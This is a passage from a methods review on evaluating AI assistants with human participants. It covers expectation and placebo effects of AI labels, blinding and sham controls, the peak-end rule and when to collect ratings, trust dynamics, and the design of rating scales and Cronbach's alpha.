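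The effect on ratings is convincing in the second experiment, where people could compare the two conditions directly. The first experiment's results are less consistent, because the more elaborate AI story had no significant effect. Both analyses left out people who failed questions about the instructions, so the results apply to participants who had understood the story.

The evidence that performance stayed the same is weaker than it looks. Kosch and colleagues planned the second experiment assuming that the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The reported test result implies a standard deviation of about 25 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse with the sham AI to 6 points better.

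Kosch and colleagues also found that the more people expected from the AI, the more puzzles they tended to solve with it than without it (r = 0.28). They take this as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But participants made their second prediction after finishing the first set of puzzles. Someone who felt they were improving would have predicted a higher score for the second set and probably achieved one, whatever they believed about the AI.

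### Warnings that did not remove the effect

If high expectations cause the bias, lowering them might reduce it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI enhances our performance*, a laboratory study of 66 people, of whom they analysed 64. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. The researchers attached electrodes to participants' fingers and said an AI would use their stress levels to adjust the pace. They told 31 people that the system was reliable and had improved performance in the past, and 33 that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Everyone then completed 200 trials with the supposed AI switched on and 200 with it switched off.

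Participants' estimates of their own scores, averaged across those given before and after the task, were 142 correct responses out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off. The researchers found no clear difference between the two descriptions and called the effect robust to negative descriptions, but the evidence is too weak for that claim. People who had read the warning rated the AI's overall effect on their performance about 0.46 points lower on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 1.00 lower to 0.06 higher. With about 32 people per group, the study had 80% power only for differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

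An online follow-up gives a better idea of what a warning can do. It recruited 95 people, analysed data from 90, and measured only their expectations. Everyone read the negative description, and 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

| Expectation of the AI | Neutral value | Understanding not enforced (44 people) | Understanding enforced (46 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
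| Overall performance (1–7) | 4 | 5.11 | 4.59 |
| Speed (0–100) | 50 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Extra correct responses out of 200 | 0 | 20.2 | 2.7 |

Participants who showed they understood that the AI made users perform worse still expected to be faster with it, though they no longer expected to be more accurate. So a warning in the instructions reduces participants' bias towards the AI if they understand it, but will not eliminate it.

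#### Small gains in speed and accuracy

Unlike the puzzle experiments, the laboratory study also reported better performance with the sham AI on. Participants responded in 604 milliseconds rather than 611, with 90.1% accuracy rather than 89.4%. Under a model of decision-making, this improvement came from faster gathering of information. In Aalto University's article for the public, *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that much previous research may have been biased towards AI systems.

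The warning about skewed ratings is reasonable, but the evidence for a gain in performance is weak. Practice made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first, more than three times the supposed effect of the AI. The analysis included a random intercept for each person but no random slope, so it did not account for differences in how the sham affected them. Kloft and colleagues report a standardized difference in response time of 0.12. For the 58 people in that analysis, an ordinary paired test on an effect of that size gives t = 0.9, which is far from significant.

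### Results from 2026

In two newer experiments, labels raised expectations or preferences, but the results differed on how much else the labels changed. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people four pairs of tools: mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The tools in each pair differed only in details such as colour and in whether the researchers called them "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" one, and ratings of the search engine rose by up to 7.1%. On the scheduling team's scale, a 7.1% rise from the older assistant's 5.50 would be 0.39 points, about half the difference the team observed.

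People rated whichever chatbot they preferred up to 11.6% higher, so the label seems to have affected ratings mainly through preference. Participants also missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse. The researchers found no larger effects than these, and they describe the effects on performance as modest.

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 28 participants used the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions: no support, predictive AI, and AI guided by a fake sensor under the other hand. Expected performance averaged 3.61 out of 7 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for both AI versions. Pointing performance was almost identical in all three conditions, and neither workload nor usability differed reliably. In interviews, however, people described the predictive AI mouse as smoother and faster, so a study that relied on interviews alone would have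 reported a benefit.

Users' expectations may have less influence with a familiar tool than with a webcam that reads emotions. A sample of 28 could also have missed a modest effect. Research on mental enhancement is similarly mixed. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people believed that a tone would help or harm their thinking. This belief changed how well they thought they had done but not how well they did. The paper also cites studies in which a sham treatment improved test scores.

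Labelling a system can lower its ratings as well as raise them. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 people choose between a large language model and a smaller, energy-efficient one. Those who chose the "eco-friendly" model reported lower satisfaction and quality, which Klesel and Messer call a placebo effect. Because participants chose their own model, differences between the two groups could also have contributed. The label "aligned" might likewise raise ratings among people who associate it with care and lower them among people who associate it with refusals.

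Expectations can also affect how careful people are. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, 30 people took more risks in a card game when they believed that a brain-computer interface was enhancing their minds. People in an oversight study might similarly check an AI's work less closely if they believe it is protecting them from mistakes.

### What researchers can hide

Participants in an uplift study inevitably know whether they have an AI system, but researchers can still hide many other details of the study.

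| What to hide | From whom | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is the "aligned" or newer one | Participants and experimenters | Neutral names, identical interfaces, assignment by software |
| The hypothesis | Participants and, where possible, experimenters | A truthful description of the task that leaves out the expected result |
| The origin of the outputs | Raters | Outputs from all conditions in random order, without names |
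| The condition labels | Analysts | Coded or shuffled labels until all decisions are final |

The scheduling team can call its assistants Green and Blue and randomise which name the newer one gets for each participant, so that a preference for one colour doesn't systematically favour either assistant. It can tell participants that it is studying how people plan their week with software, and explain the full purpose afterwards. Someone who did not build either assistant should run the sessions, and the invitation should not mention who built them.

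Medical researchers more often manage patients' expectations than those of the people who treat them. *Blinding and sham control methods in trials*, a review of trials of physical and psychological treatments for pain, found that 16.2% of the trials told patients that all the treatments were effective, but only 4.8% tried to raise the expectations of those who delivered the sham. Horing, Beadle and colleagues (2020), in *A virtual experimenter does not increase placebo hypoalgesia*, avoided the problem of experimenters' expectations by having a computer-controlled character give the instructions. Recorded instructions would do the same for most AI studies, and a written rule about which questions the experimenter may answer would limit differences in how much help participants get.

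An analyst who sees the conditions coded as X and Y can still guess that the one with the higher scores is the newer assistant. To prevent this, a colleague can randomly swap the two labels within each participant's data. The analyst then chooses exclusions and writes the analysis without seeing the real effect, and runs it only once on the correct labels. Preregistration also limits the analyst's freedom to adjust these choices to suit the results, by fixing them in advance.

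#### Style that gives a model away

Removing a model's name may not hide its identity, because regular users may recognise the model by its greetings, headings, answer length, typical refusals or response speed.

Differences in completeness can also reveal the condition. *AI Prototyper* (2026) tested a tool that helps designers create app screens. Ten practitioners rated anonymised designs on how well they met requirements. Designs made with the tool averaged 7.64 out of 9, and those made without it averaged 4.77. But some of the designs made without the tool may have been unfinished. A half-empty screen deserves a low score for missing components, but it may also lead a rater to guess which group it came from, and that guess could affect scores for colour or wording.

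Researchers who use language models as raters need the same precautions. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge each other's texts with true labels, false labels and no labels. Claude's texts scored 60% under their true label and 18.48% when the researchers labelled them as Gemini's. With the labels hidden, each model still favoured its own text, choosing it 45% to 50% of the time. The models may have recognised their own style or simply preferred it.

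How much style to remove depends on the claim being tested. To judge whether drafts break a goal, the scheduling team can convert every draft into a plain list of times and events, which removes tone and layout. If the claim is that people find the newer assistant more respectful, the team needs to keep the tone because it is part of what they want to measure, but they can still standardise response times and delete the assistants' names.

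### Sham controls

A *sham control* is a condition in which participants believe they are using the new system, but the feature under test is missing. Comparing the working system with a sham shows what the system adds to the effect of belief. The studies by Kosch and Kloft instead compared a sham with no system, to measure the effect of belief alone.

Suppose the scheduling team runs three conditions and gets these average ratings:

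| What participants use | What the team tells them | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | It is the older one | 5.50 |
| Older assistant | It is the new one | 5.90 |
| Newer assistant | It is the new one | 6.25 |

The label accounts for 0.40 points and the assistant for 0.35. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would attribute all 0.75 points to the assistant. A fourth condition, in which participants use the newer assistant but believe it is the older one, would show whether the label has the same effect for both assistants. Psychologists call the four-condition version a balanced placebo design.

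Sham controls are rare in research on human-computer interaction. Kosch and colleagues searched a major computing library for work on placebo effects and found 27 relevant publications, four of which used a sham control. One reason is that adding a third condition costs more, since it needs more participants. Another is that sham controls involve deception, which researchers have to justify to an ethics board and explain to participants afterwards, and they have to let participants withdraw their data. In many comparisons of two models, researchers can keep participants unaware of the condition without deceiving them by giving the models neutral names.

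A sham also has to match the real system in everything except the missing feature. In *AI Washing*, the fake sensor occupied participants' left hand, and average usability was 73.3 out of 100, against 83.2 for the plain mouse. The difference was not reliable, but if it was real, the physical set-up may have caused it. The description has to match too. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (Sandra, Olson and colleagues, 2023), a randomised trial, found that a sham treatment for pain works better if people believe it is tailored to them. An assistant that is said to "learn your values" therefore needs a sham described in the same way.

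If a sham is impossible, Kosch and colleagues recommend measuring participants' expectations before they use the system and adjusting for them in the analysis. This is better than ignoring expectations, but people who expect to do well may also be more skilled, and the adjustment cannot fully separate the effects of expectation and skill.

### Checking whether blinding worked

Researchers can ask participants and raters which condition they think they had, with "don't know" as an option. Suppose 26 of the team's 40 participants correctly identify the newer assistant, eight get it wrong and six don't know. An index from clinical trials subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones and divides by the total, giving (26 − 8)/40 = 0.45. Guessing would give 0 on average, and 1 means that everyone answered correctly. If the 34 people who chose had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would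 occur only 0.3% of the time.

Participants' guesses about their condition depend on when the team asks. At the end of a study, people may identify the newer assistant because it wrote better drafts, which is a sign that the assistant works, not that blinding failed. The team should therefore also ask after the first few trials, and ask for reasons. Blinding is a concern if participants recognised the assistant's writing style, but not if they only noticed that it worked better.

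Studies that deceive participants should ask whether they believed the deception before revealing it. Kloft and colleagues asked afterwards, and only 27 of 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, while 27 reported partial belief and 10 none. Some of those who reported doubts may have become sceptical only in hindsight. The difference in response time was no larger among believers, which fits poorly with the idea that belief caused it. *AI Washing* asked about deception before revealing it, and no participant had suspected any.

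If the blinding check fails, the team should report the guesses and treat its ratings as those of an unblinded study. It should not limit the analysis to people who guessed wrong. They may be less attentive or less experienced than the others, so the team would lose the benefit of random assignment.

### When expectations belong in the result

Outside the laboratory, people know that they are using an AI system, and often that it is new, so a blinded study leaves out part of what they would experience in real use. Kosch and colleagues suggest that designers could improve the user's experience by shaping expectations. According to Dell and colleagues, *Into the wild* (2011), a paper on field trials of new technology, found that participants changed how they used a system partly to provide good data, and argued that demand characteristics, such as this wish to assist the researcher, help to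 make such trials possible.

Participants can know their condition when a study measures the combined effect of having an AI system and knowing about it. If a company wants to know how satisfied its staff will be in the month after it announces a new assistant, it should announce the assistant and ask them. An uplift study can also legitimately measure the effect of giving people an AI system they know they have, because they would know in practice. If confidence in the AI makes them persist longer, the extra persistence is part of the effect of access.

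The argument is weaker for claims about the future, because an assistant's novelty wears off. It also covers only the expectations that users will have outside the study. Politeness towards the researcher who built the assistant should be excluded from the estimate, because that researcher will not be present when users are at work. In a field trial, such politeness may keep people using a system that they would otherwise have abandoned.

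The defence fails for a claim that one model is better aligned than another, because a label can change how people see a model without changing what the model does. It also fails for claims that people can oversee a system, where misplaced confidence is one of the dangers under study. The scheduling team can still introduce its assistant as new if it has a reason to, as long as a blinded checker scores the first drafts.

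## Choosing when to ask for ratings

In the original scheduling study, participants completed all 40 trials before they rated either assistant. They gave a *retrospective rating*, a single rating of the whole experience given after many trials. The alternative is a *momentary rating*, given during a trial or directly after it.

Momentary and retrospective ratings can differ even when everyone answers honestly. To give a momentary rating, people only have to judge what has just happened. To give a retrospective rating, they have to recall the trials and combine them into one number, and they may not weight every trial equally.

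### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last moments. Its length makes little difference, an effect psychologists call *duration neglect*.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which people read another person's discomfort ratings, supposedly taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. If they had added up the ratings, the longer series would have seemed worse, with a total of 19 against 15. Its average is only slightly lower (4.75 against 5), but the mean of its highest and last ratings is 6, against 8 for the shorter series.

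Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In a short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the researchers warmed the water by about one degree without telling them. The researchers counterbalanced the order of the trials. Students rated their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Their ratings after 60 seconds were almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3). During the extra 30 seconds, the ratings fell by 2.7 points, but most students still found the water unpleasant.

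When the students later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Seventeen of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people often know how long an experience lasted but do not use this knowledge when they evaluate the experience.

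*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) describes a randomised trial that found a similar effect in a hospital. At the end of some patients' colonoscopies, doctors briefly kept the instrument still so that the last moments hurt less. These patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant, and more of them returned for another.

### Ratings of mental work

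Checking an assistant's drafts is more like doing mental arithmetic than enduring cold water. In *Mental effort and discomfort* (Hsu, Propp and colleagues, 2018), 401 students watched a series of numbers and added each new number to the one before it. The researchers randomly assigned students to between five and nine blocks of about a minute each. The first and last blocks were always of medium difficulty, with one easy and one hard block in between. After every block, students rated their current effort and discomfort from 1 to 7. After the last block, they answered unrelated questions for three to six minutes, then rated their total effort and discomfort.

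| Measure taken during the task | Correlation with remembered discomfort | Correlation with remembered effort |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rating | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Last rating | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Average rating | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Number of blocks | −0.03 | −0.03 |

Students who had worked nearly twice as long did not report more total discomfort, which is clear evidence of duration neglect. The evidence that the peak and the end shape remembered discomfort is weaker, because together they explained 73% of its variation and the average alone explained about as much (0.86² = 0.74).

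These correlations are also of limited use for comparing systems. Someone who tends to give high ratings will do so both during and after the task, which makes every momentary measure correlate with the retrospective one. Retrospective ratings would distort a comparison of two assistants if they were too high or too low for one of them. In Hsu and colleagues' study, retrospective ratings were higher on average than momentary ones. Remembered discomfort averaged 4.17, about halfway between the average momentary rating (3.84) and the mean of peak and end (4.46). Remembered effort averaged 5.09, closer to the mean of peak and end (5.17) than to the average momentary rating (4.68). The wording may explain part of the difference, since students rated their "current" level during the task and their "total" afterwards.

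*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and provides the best estimate of the size of the peak-end effect. Peak and end correlated with retrospective evaluations at 0.58 (confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66). This is a large effect, stronger than that of the first or least intense moment. Duration had practically no effect. But the overall average predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did.

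### Where the average predicts better

Experiences with many different parts seem to follow the peak-end rule less closely. In *From Experience to Memory*, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019) showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes, in which two scientists celebrate waking an android and one later kills the other. Students retold the film, rated how positive or negative each episode had felt, and rated the whole film both immediately and a week later. The average of all episode ratings predicted the overall ratings better than the peak and end did. But the students rated the episodes after the film, so they relied on memory for these ratings too. The average overall rating straight after the film was also 5.9, closer to the mean of the most positive moment and the end (5.5) than to the average of all episodes (4.9).

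When people rate a longer period, the average of their feelings also predicts the rating better than the peak and end do. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. When people evaluated a whole day, the best predictor was the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, and the end of the day hardly mattered. For holidays of 2 to 16 days, the daily average best predicted how happy people remembered being. The delay before the rating matters too. Peak and end predict evaluations made soon after an experience, but somewhere between three and seven weeks later people start to rely more on their general knowledge of such events. Duration can also regain its influence if something draws attention to it, such as a clock or a long wait.

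In a laboratory session with an AI system, participants usually complete similar trials within an hour or so and give a rating a few minutes later. This is more like the arithmetic task than the holiday, so the peak and end probably have some extra influence on the rating. A month with a chatbot is more like the holiday, and a long conversation on several subjects may be more like the film.

One study of software supports the comparison with short tasks. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn four or eight words with an app. The students' overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the mean of their peak and end ratings, but at only 0.31 with the average across all pages. The students had rated the pages while watching a recording of their session, so memory may again have influenced those page ratings.

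In a second experiment with 56 students, Xie and Li added warm colours and cartoon-like figures to the page that announced completion, the final check-in page, both or neither. Decorating either page raised ratings of the whole session. An assistant that ends with a cheerful message might likewise get higher ratings without writing better drafts.

### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose participants complete 20 trials with each of three assistants and rate every trial from 1 to 7. During the session, one assistant improves, one gets worse, and one stays the same.

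| Assistant | Trials 1–10 | Trials 11–20 | Average | Peak | End | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Declining | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | **5** |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

If people follow the peak-end rule exactly, they rate the improving assistant one point higher in retrospect than the declining one, even though their average satisfaction with both was the same. Defining the peak as the worst moment would lower the ratings to 5 for the improving assistant and 4 for the declining one, but the difference would still be one point because it comes entirely from the final moment.

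People probably don't follow the rule exactly. If their retrospective ratings weight the mean of peak and end by w and the average by 1 − w, the gap is w points. The averages from the arithmetic task correspond to a w of roughly 0.5 for discomfort and 0.8 for effort. The gap would then be 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as large as the 0.75-point difference the scheduling team observed.

This matters most for systems that learn during a session. Suppose a team compares an adaptive assistant with a fixed one, and the momentary ratings of the two assistants follow the improving and steady rows, respectively. A single retrospective rating at the end would favour the adaptive assistant by as much as one point. The team might wrongly conclude that people were more satisfied with it over the session. The team might also conclude that the assistant had learned, but the retrospective rating can't show this,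 because a fixed assistant that earned a 6 on every trial would get the same one.

It is reasonable for a late rating to give more weight to recent drafts. If an assistant has learned what its user wants, its last ten drafts predict the quality of next week's drafts better than its first ten do. But a team that makes this argument can compare ratings of the last ten trials directly, which gives 6 for the adaptive assistant and 5 for the fixed one. To claim that the assistant learned, the team has to show that the adaptive assistant's ratings rose more than the fixed one's, because users also improve with practice.

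One bad trial can have a similar effect. If an assistant earns nineteen 6s and then a 2, its average rating is 5.8, but the mean of its highest and last ratings is 4. If the 2 came on trial 8 instead, the mean of the highest and last ratings would be 6. The team should therefore vary the order of the tasks so that a difficult one does not always come last.

### Trust during and after a task

Trust changes with each success and failure, so a single rating at the end of a study misses these changes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tracked them by collecting a rating after each of 40 trials. The 75 participants first studied a series of pictures, then had to pick out a picture they had seen before in each trial. They made a first choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They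 then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0, so it took about three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. Trust has plenty of time to recover after an error on trial 5 but none after an error on trial 40. Two aids that make the same number of errors can therefore end with different levels of trust. A severe early failure can also leave a lasting impression, so late errors do not always do more harm.

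The participant's own result also affected trust. When people's first choice was right but the aid's advice was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one, even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A momentary rating can therefore reflect how the trial turned out as well as what the system did.

After the last trial, participants also filled in two trust questionnaires.

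| Reliability of the aid | Trust after trial 40 | 12-item questionnaire | 8-item questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

Raising reliability from 70% to 80% appeared to increase trust by 17 points on the single rating, but by about 3 on the two questionnaires. Timing is unlikely to explain the difference, since people answered all three at the end of the experiment. The questions differed, and the longer questionnaire included statements about deception and harm. Researchers who want to know how timing affects ratings need to ask the same question each time.

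This complicates the most striking result on trust during and after a task, from *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* by Maehigashi and Yamada (2023). They recruited 100 people online to name the emotions in 40 photographs of faces. For each photograph, participants saw how long their partner would need to answer, from 1 to 20 seconds, and decided whether to let it. They believed the partner was an AI, a robot or a person, but it did not exist, and they never saw any answers from it. Participants rated their trust repeatedly during the task on a single seven-point question, and afterwards rated how well eight words, such as "reliable" and "skilled", described the partner.

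Longer waits lowered trust during the task. But people's average trust during the task was not significantly correlated with their ratings afterwards for the AI (r = −0.11) or the supposed human partner (r = −0.16). The correlation was 0.40 for the robot and 0.64 in a second experiment, in which 17 students worked beside a real robot.

With 30 people in the AI condition, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.45 to 0.26, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely but a weak one is possible. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that some people found the AI's longest waits intolerable and gave it much lower ratings afterwards. That would be consistent with the worst moments having an outsized influence, but they did not test this explanation, and the change of question could also have weakened the correlation. Even so, a researcher should not assume that a trust questionnaire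 at the end measures the trust people had while deciding whether to rely on the AI.

#### Letting people choose when to answer

Researchers can also leave the timing to participants. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) had 65 people direct a robot arm that stored cargo in a simulated space station. Participants could move an on-screen trust slider whenever they liked. One version of the robot's software put every item in the right place, while the other misplaced half.

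Participants moved the slider during only 27% of the actions they watched (556 of 2,061). Most ratings came during the last of the four actions in a trial. The statistical model implies that participants were about seven to ten times as likely to give a rating at any given moment once the robot had put the item down. They apparently waited for the outcome before judging.

The slider does not interrupt participants, but it leaves gaps that are hard to interpret. A participant who does not move it may have unchanged trust, be busy, or have forgotten about it. The ratings also over-represent moments when something noticeable happened, so their average is not the average trust over the session. Dekarske and colleagues note that resetting the slider and prompting participants would produce more ratings but distract them from the task. Even an optional slider can affect behaviour, since one participant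 moved it to see whether the robot would react.

### What repeated asking does to participants

Asking a question during a task takes participants' time and attention, and it can change what they do. A participant who expects to be asked "How well did this match your goals?" after every draft may start looking for mismatches. Participants would then catch more wrong drafts than they would at work, where nobody asks. In an oversight study, this could make people seem better supervisors than they are.

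Earlier answers may also influence later ones. Someone who has just given a 5 may stay near it to appear consistent. At the end, people may recall the numbers they gave instead of the experience, which would bring the retrospective rating closer to the average of their earlier ratings.

Kahneman and colleagues suspected that continuous reporting had made the worst and last moments more noticeable, so they repeated the cold-water experiment without it. This time 24 of 37 people (65%) chose the long trial, compared with 69% before. The result suggests that the preference does not depend on continuous reporting, but the samples were small. The confidence interval for the change runs from a 26-point drop to an 18-point rise, and the repeat experiment's result alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

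The scheduling team could check for such effects by asking all participants for retrospective ratings but only a random half for momentary ones. It could then compare the two groups' retrospective ratings and the number of wrong drafts each group caught. With 20 people in each group, though, the comparison would reliably detect only very large effects.

### Comparing the options

The numbers below assume that each participant completes 20 trials with each of two assistants and answers one question at a time.

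| When to ask | Questions per participant | Interruption | Risk that asking changes behaviour | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every trial | 40 | Constant | High, because people expect the question | Following changes from trial to trial |
| After sampled trials (one in five) | 8 | Occasional | Moderate, if people cannot predict the trials | The average over the session and a rough trend |
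| After each block of ten trials | 4 | Only between blocks | Low at first, higher once people know the question | Comparing early and late trials |
| At the end of the session | 2 | None | None during the task | What people remember and might act on |

Asking after every trial is practical if the question is short. In the picture task, participants tested in person took just under nine minutes on average to complete 40 trials, each with two choices, a confidence rating and a trust rating. Using the 13-item scale for perceived value alignment after each of those trials would require 520 answers per person. Momentary ratings therefore usually rely on one question, which cannot cover every aspect of trust or alignment.

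Having participants rate a random sample of trials provides most of the information from rating every trial, with much less effort. If one person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point across trials, the average of four randomly chosen ratings will typically differ from the average of all 20 by about 0.45 points. Over 40 participants, this sampling error contributes a standard error of only about 0.10 points to the difference between the assistants. Choosing one trial at random from each set of five consecutive trials ensures that the sample covers the whole session.

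Ratings after each block still depend on memory, but over a shorter period. For the improving assistant, ratings of 4 and 6 would show the change that a single rating hides. If the team asks only once per assistant, it should do so directly after that assistant's last trial. Participants in the original study rated the older assistant 20 trials after last using it. The drawback of asking right away is that participants know the questions when they start with the second assistant, which is another reason to counterbalance the order.

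A retrospective rating is the right measure for claims about what people will do next, because people decide from memory whether to keep an assistant or recommend it to a colleague, just as the students chose which trial to repeat. Researchers should collect the rating about as long after the session as the real decision would occur. The link between memory and choice can still be weak. In the arithmetic task, peak and final discomfort together explained only 5% of the variation in willingness to do another such task.

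Retrospective ratings are poor evidence of how well a system served people throughout a session, or how much they trusted it when they made a decision. They are also a risky way to estimate a total. Developers in METR's study, for example, misjudged how AI affected their speed.

If the scheduling team wants to measure perceived alignment, it can combine two of these options. In one random trial out of every five, it asks a single question about the draft, after the participant has accepted or corrected it but before they get any feedback on the result. That way the question cannot affect that trial's decision, and the trial's feedback cannot affect the answer. After each assistant's last trial, participants fill in the full 13-item scale. Each person gives 34 answers in total, fewer than if the team asked one question after every trial. The team should decide in advance which measure will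 test its main claim, because an assistant that improves during the session may rate higher on only one of them.

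## Building rating scales and handling ceiling effects

The scheduling team plans to replace its single question, "How aligned was it with your goals?", with a 13-item scale. Because that question offered seven answers, a careless paper might call it a seven-item scale. A *Likert item* is one statement that people rate for agreement, such as "The assistant understood what I wanted". A *Likert scale* is a set of such items about one attitude, whose scores researchers add up or average. The seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are *response options*. One item with seven options is still one item. (The team's question was not strictly a Likert item, since it contained no statement to agree with, but the same statistics apply.)

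The number of items matters because every answer contains some noise. One participant may take "aligned" to mean obedient and another may take it to mean helpful. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If one item has reliability r, and errors on different items are independent, the average of k similar items has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

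Suppose half of the variation in one item is noise, so r = 0.5. Four such items have a reliability of 0.8. Noise shrinks an observed effect size by the square root of the reliability, so a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.35 with one item and 0.45 with four. A between-subjects study needs about 127 people per group to detect this difference with 80% power using one item, but only 80 using four. Adding three questions, which take a few seconds each, can therefore reduce the required sample by 94 people across the two groups.

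### Items, options and wording

In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) draw on a review of measurement research to recommend at least four items for complex attitudes such as trust. They accept a single item for something simple and concrete, such as how much a person likes a product. They also advise keeping the whole survey under 40 items, because people start to answer carelessly after several minutes.

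Researchers agree less about the number of response options. One study that Schrum and colleagues cite found that scales with four or fewer options were the least reliable and those with seven to nine were the most reliable. Another found no further benefit above six, and a third found that answers got worse above eleven. Schrum and colleagues settle on five to nine. Seven is a sensible default, and going from one item to four will improve a study much more than going from seven options to nine.

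A neutral midpoint lets people express indifference, but it also lets them answer without thinking. Schrum and colleagues suggest including one when people may have no opinion yet, for instance when rating their trust in a robot they have not met. Researchers may prefer to omit the midpoint after participants have worked with the robot. The scheduling team's participants will have used each assistant for 20 trials, but some may still feel neutral, and without a midpoint they would have to invent a preference.

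Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read (*acquiescence bias*). In one experiment, 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with its negative version. A balanced scale corrects for this by using equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Researchers reverse the scores on the negative ones, so a 6 becomes a 2 on a seven-point item, and the tendency to agree cancels out. However, "The assistant ignored my wishes" is not the exact opposite of "The assistant respected my wishes", and people misread negative statements more often. Schrum and colleagues found the evidence too divided to recommend for or against balanced scales. The 2026 value-alignment scale has this problem too, since its two factors coincide with positive and negative wording.

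When a study compares two assistants, acquiescence raises the scores of both and usually has little effect on the difference between them. But if a scale has only positive statements, acquiescence pushes answers towards the top and leaves less room to show that one assistant is better.

### Cronbach's alpha and its limits

Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha to show that the items belong together. For items with equal variances, it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r̄:

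alpha = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

This formula for alpha is the earlier one with the average correlation between items in place of one item's reliability. Many researchers consider an alpha of 0.7 acceptable. But alpha rises with the number of items, even when the items are only loosely related. At an average correlation of 0.2, a four-item scale has an alpha of 0.50 and a twenty-item scale has an alpha of 0.83.

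A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures a single attitude. Suppose the team writes five items about politeness and five about accuracy. Items on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and items on different subjects do not correlate at all. The average correlation over all 45 pairs is 0.27, which gives an alpha of 0.78. The scale passes the usual test, but its total score mixes two unrelated opinions, so a polite but inaccurate assistant could get the same total as one that is more accurate but less polite.

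Factor analysis would reveal the two groups of items, but it needs a large sample. A common rule is ten participants per item, so a new 13-item scale would need 130 people before the study begins. A team with 40 participants can't validate its own scale and should use an existing one, with the original wording and response options.

Even a scale with one factor and a high alpha may measure the wrong thing, such as an assistant's friendliness instead of its alignment.

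### How often researchers follow these rules

Schrum and colleagues examined 110 papers with Likert-type data published from 2016 to 2019 at the main conference on human-robot interaction (HRI). Only three used a properly designed scale and tested it properly.

| Fault | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not report checking the assumptions of their statistical tests | 56% |
| Used too few items, reported no alpha or described the scale unclearly | 37% |
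| Reported means and standard deviations of single items | 31% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Ran tests such as the t-test on single items without checking for skew | 21% |
| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for it | 11% |

These faults differ greatly in importance. Calling a single item a scale misleads readers but changes no result. Failing to correct for several tests can change the conclusion. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to the papers with that fault, on average 40% of each paper's results stopped being significant. The most common fault is one of the less serious ones, because formal checks for normality miss large departures in small samples and flag trivial ones in large samples. Some researchers would also dispute that reporting the mean of a single item is a fault. So "3 of 110" describes how rarely papers met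 a strict standard, and Schrum and colleagues say that it does not refute any paper's conclusions. They also admit to breaking the rules in their own earlier work.

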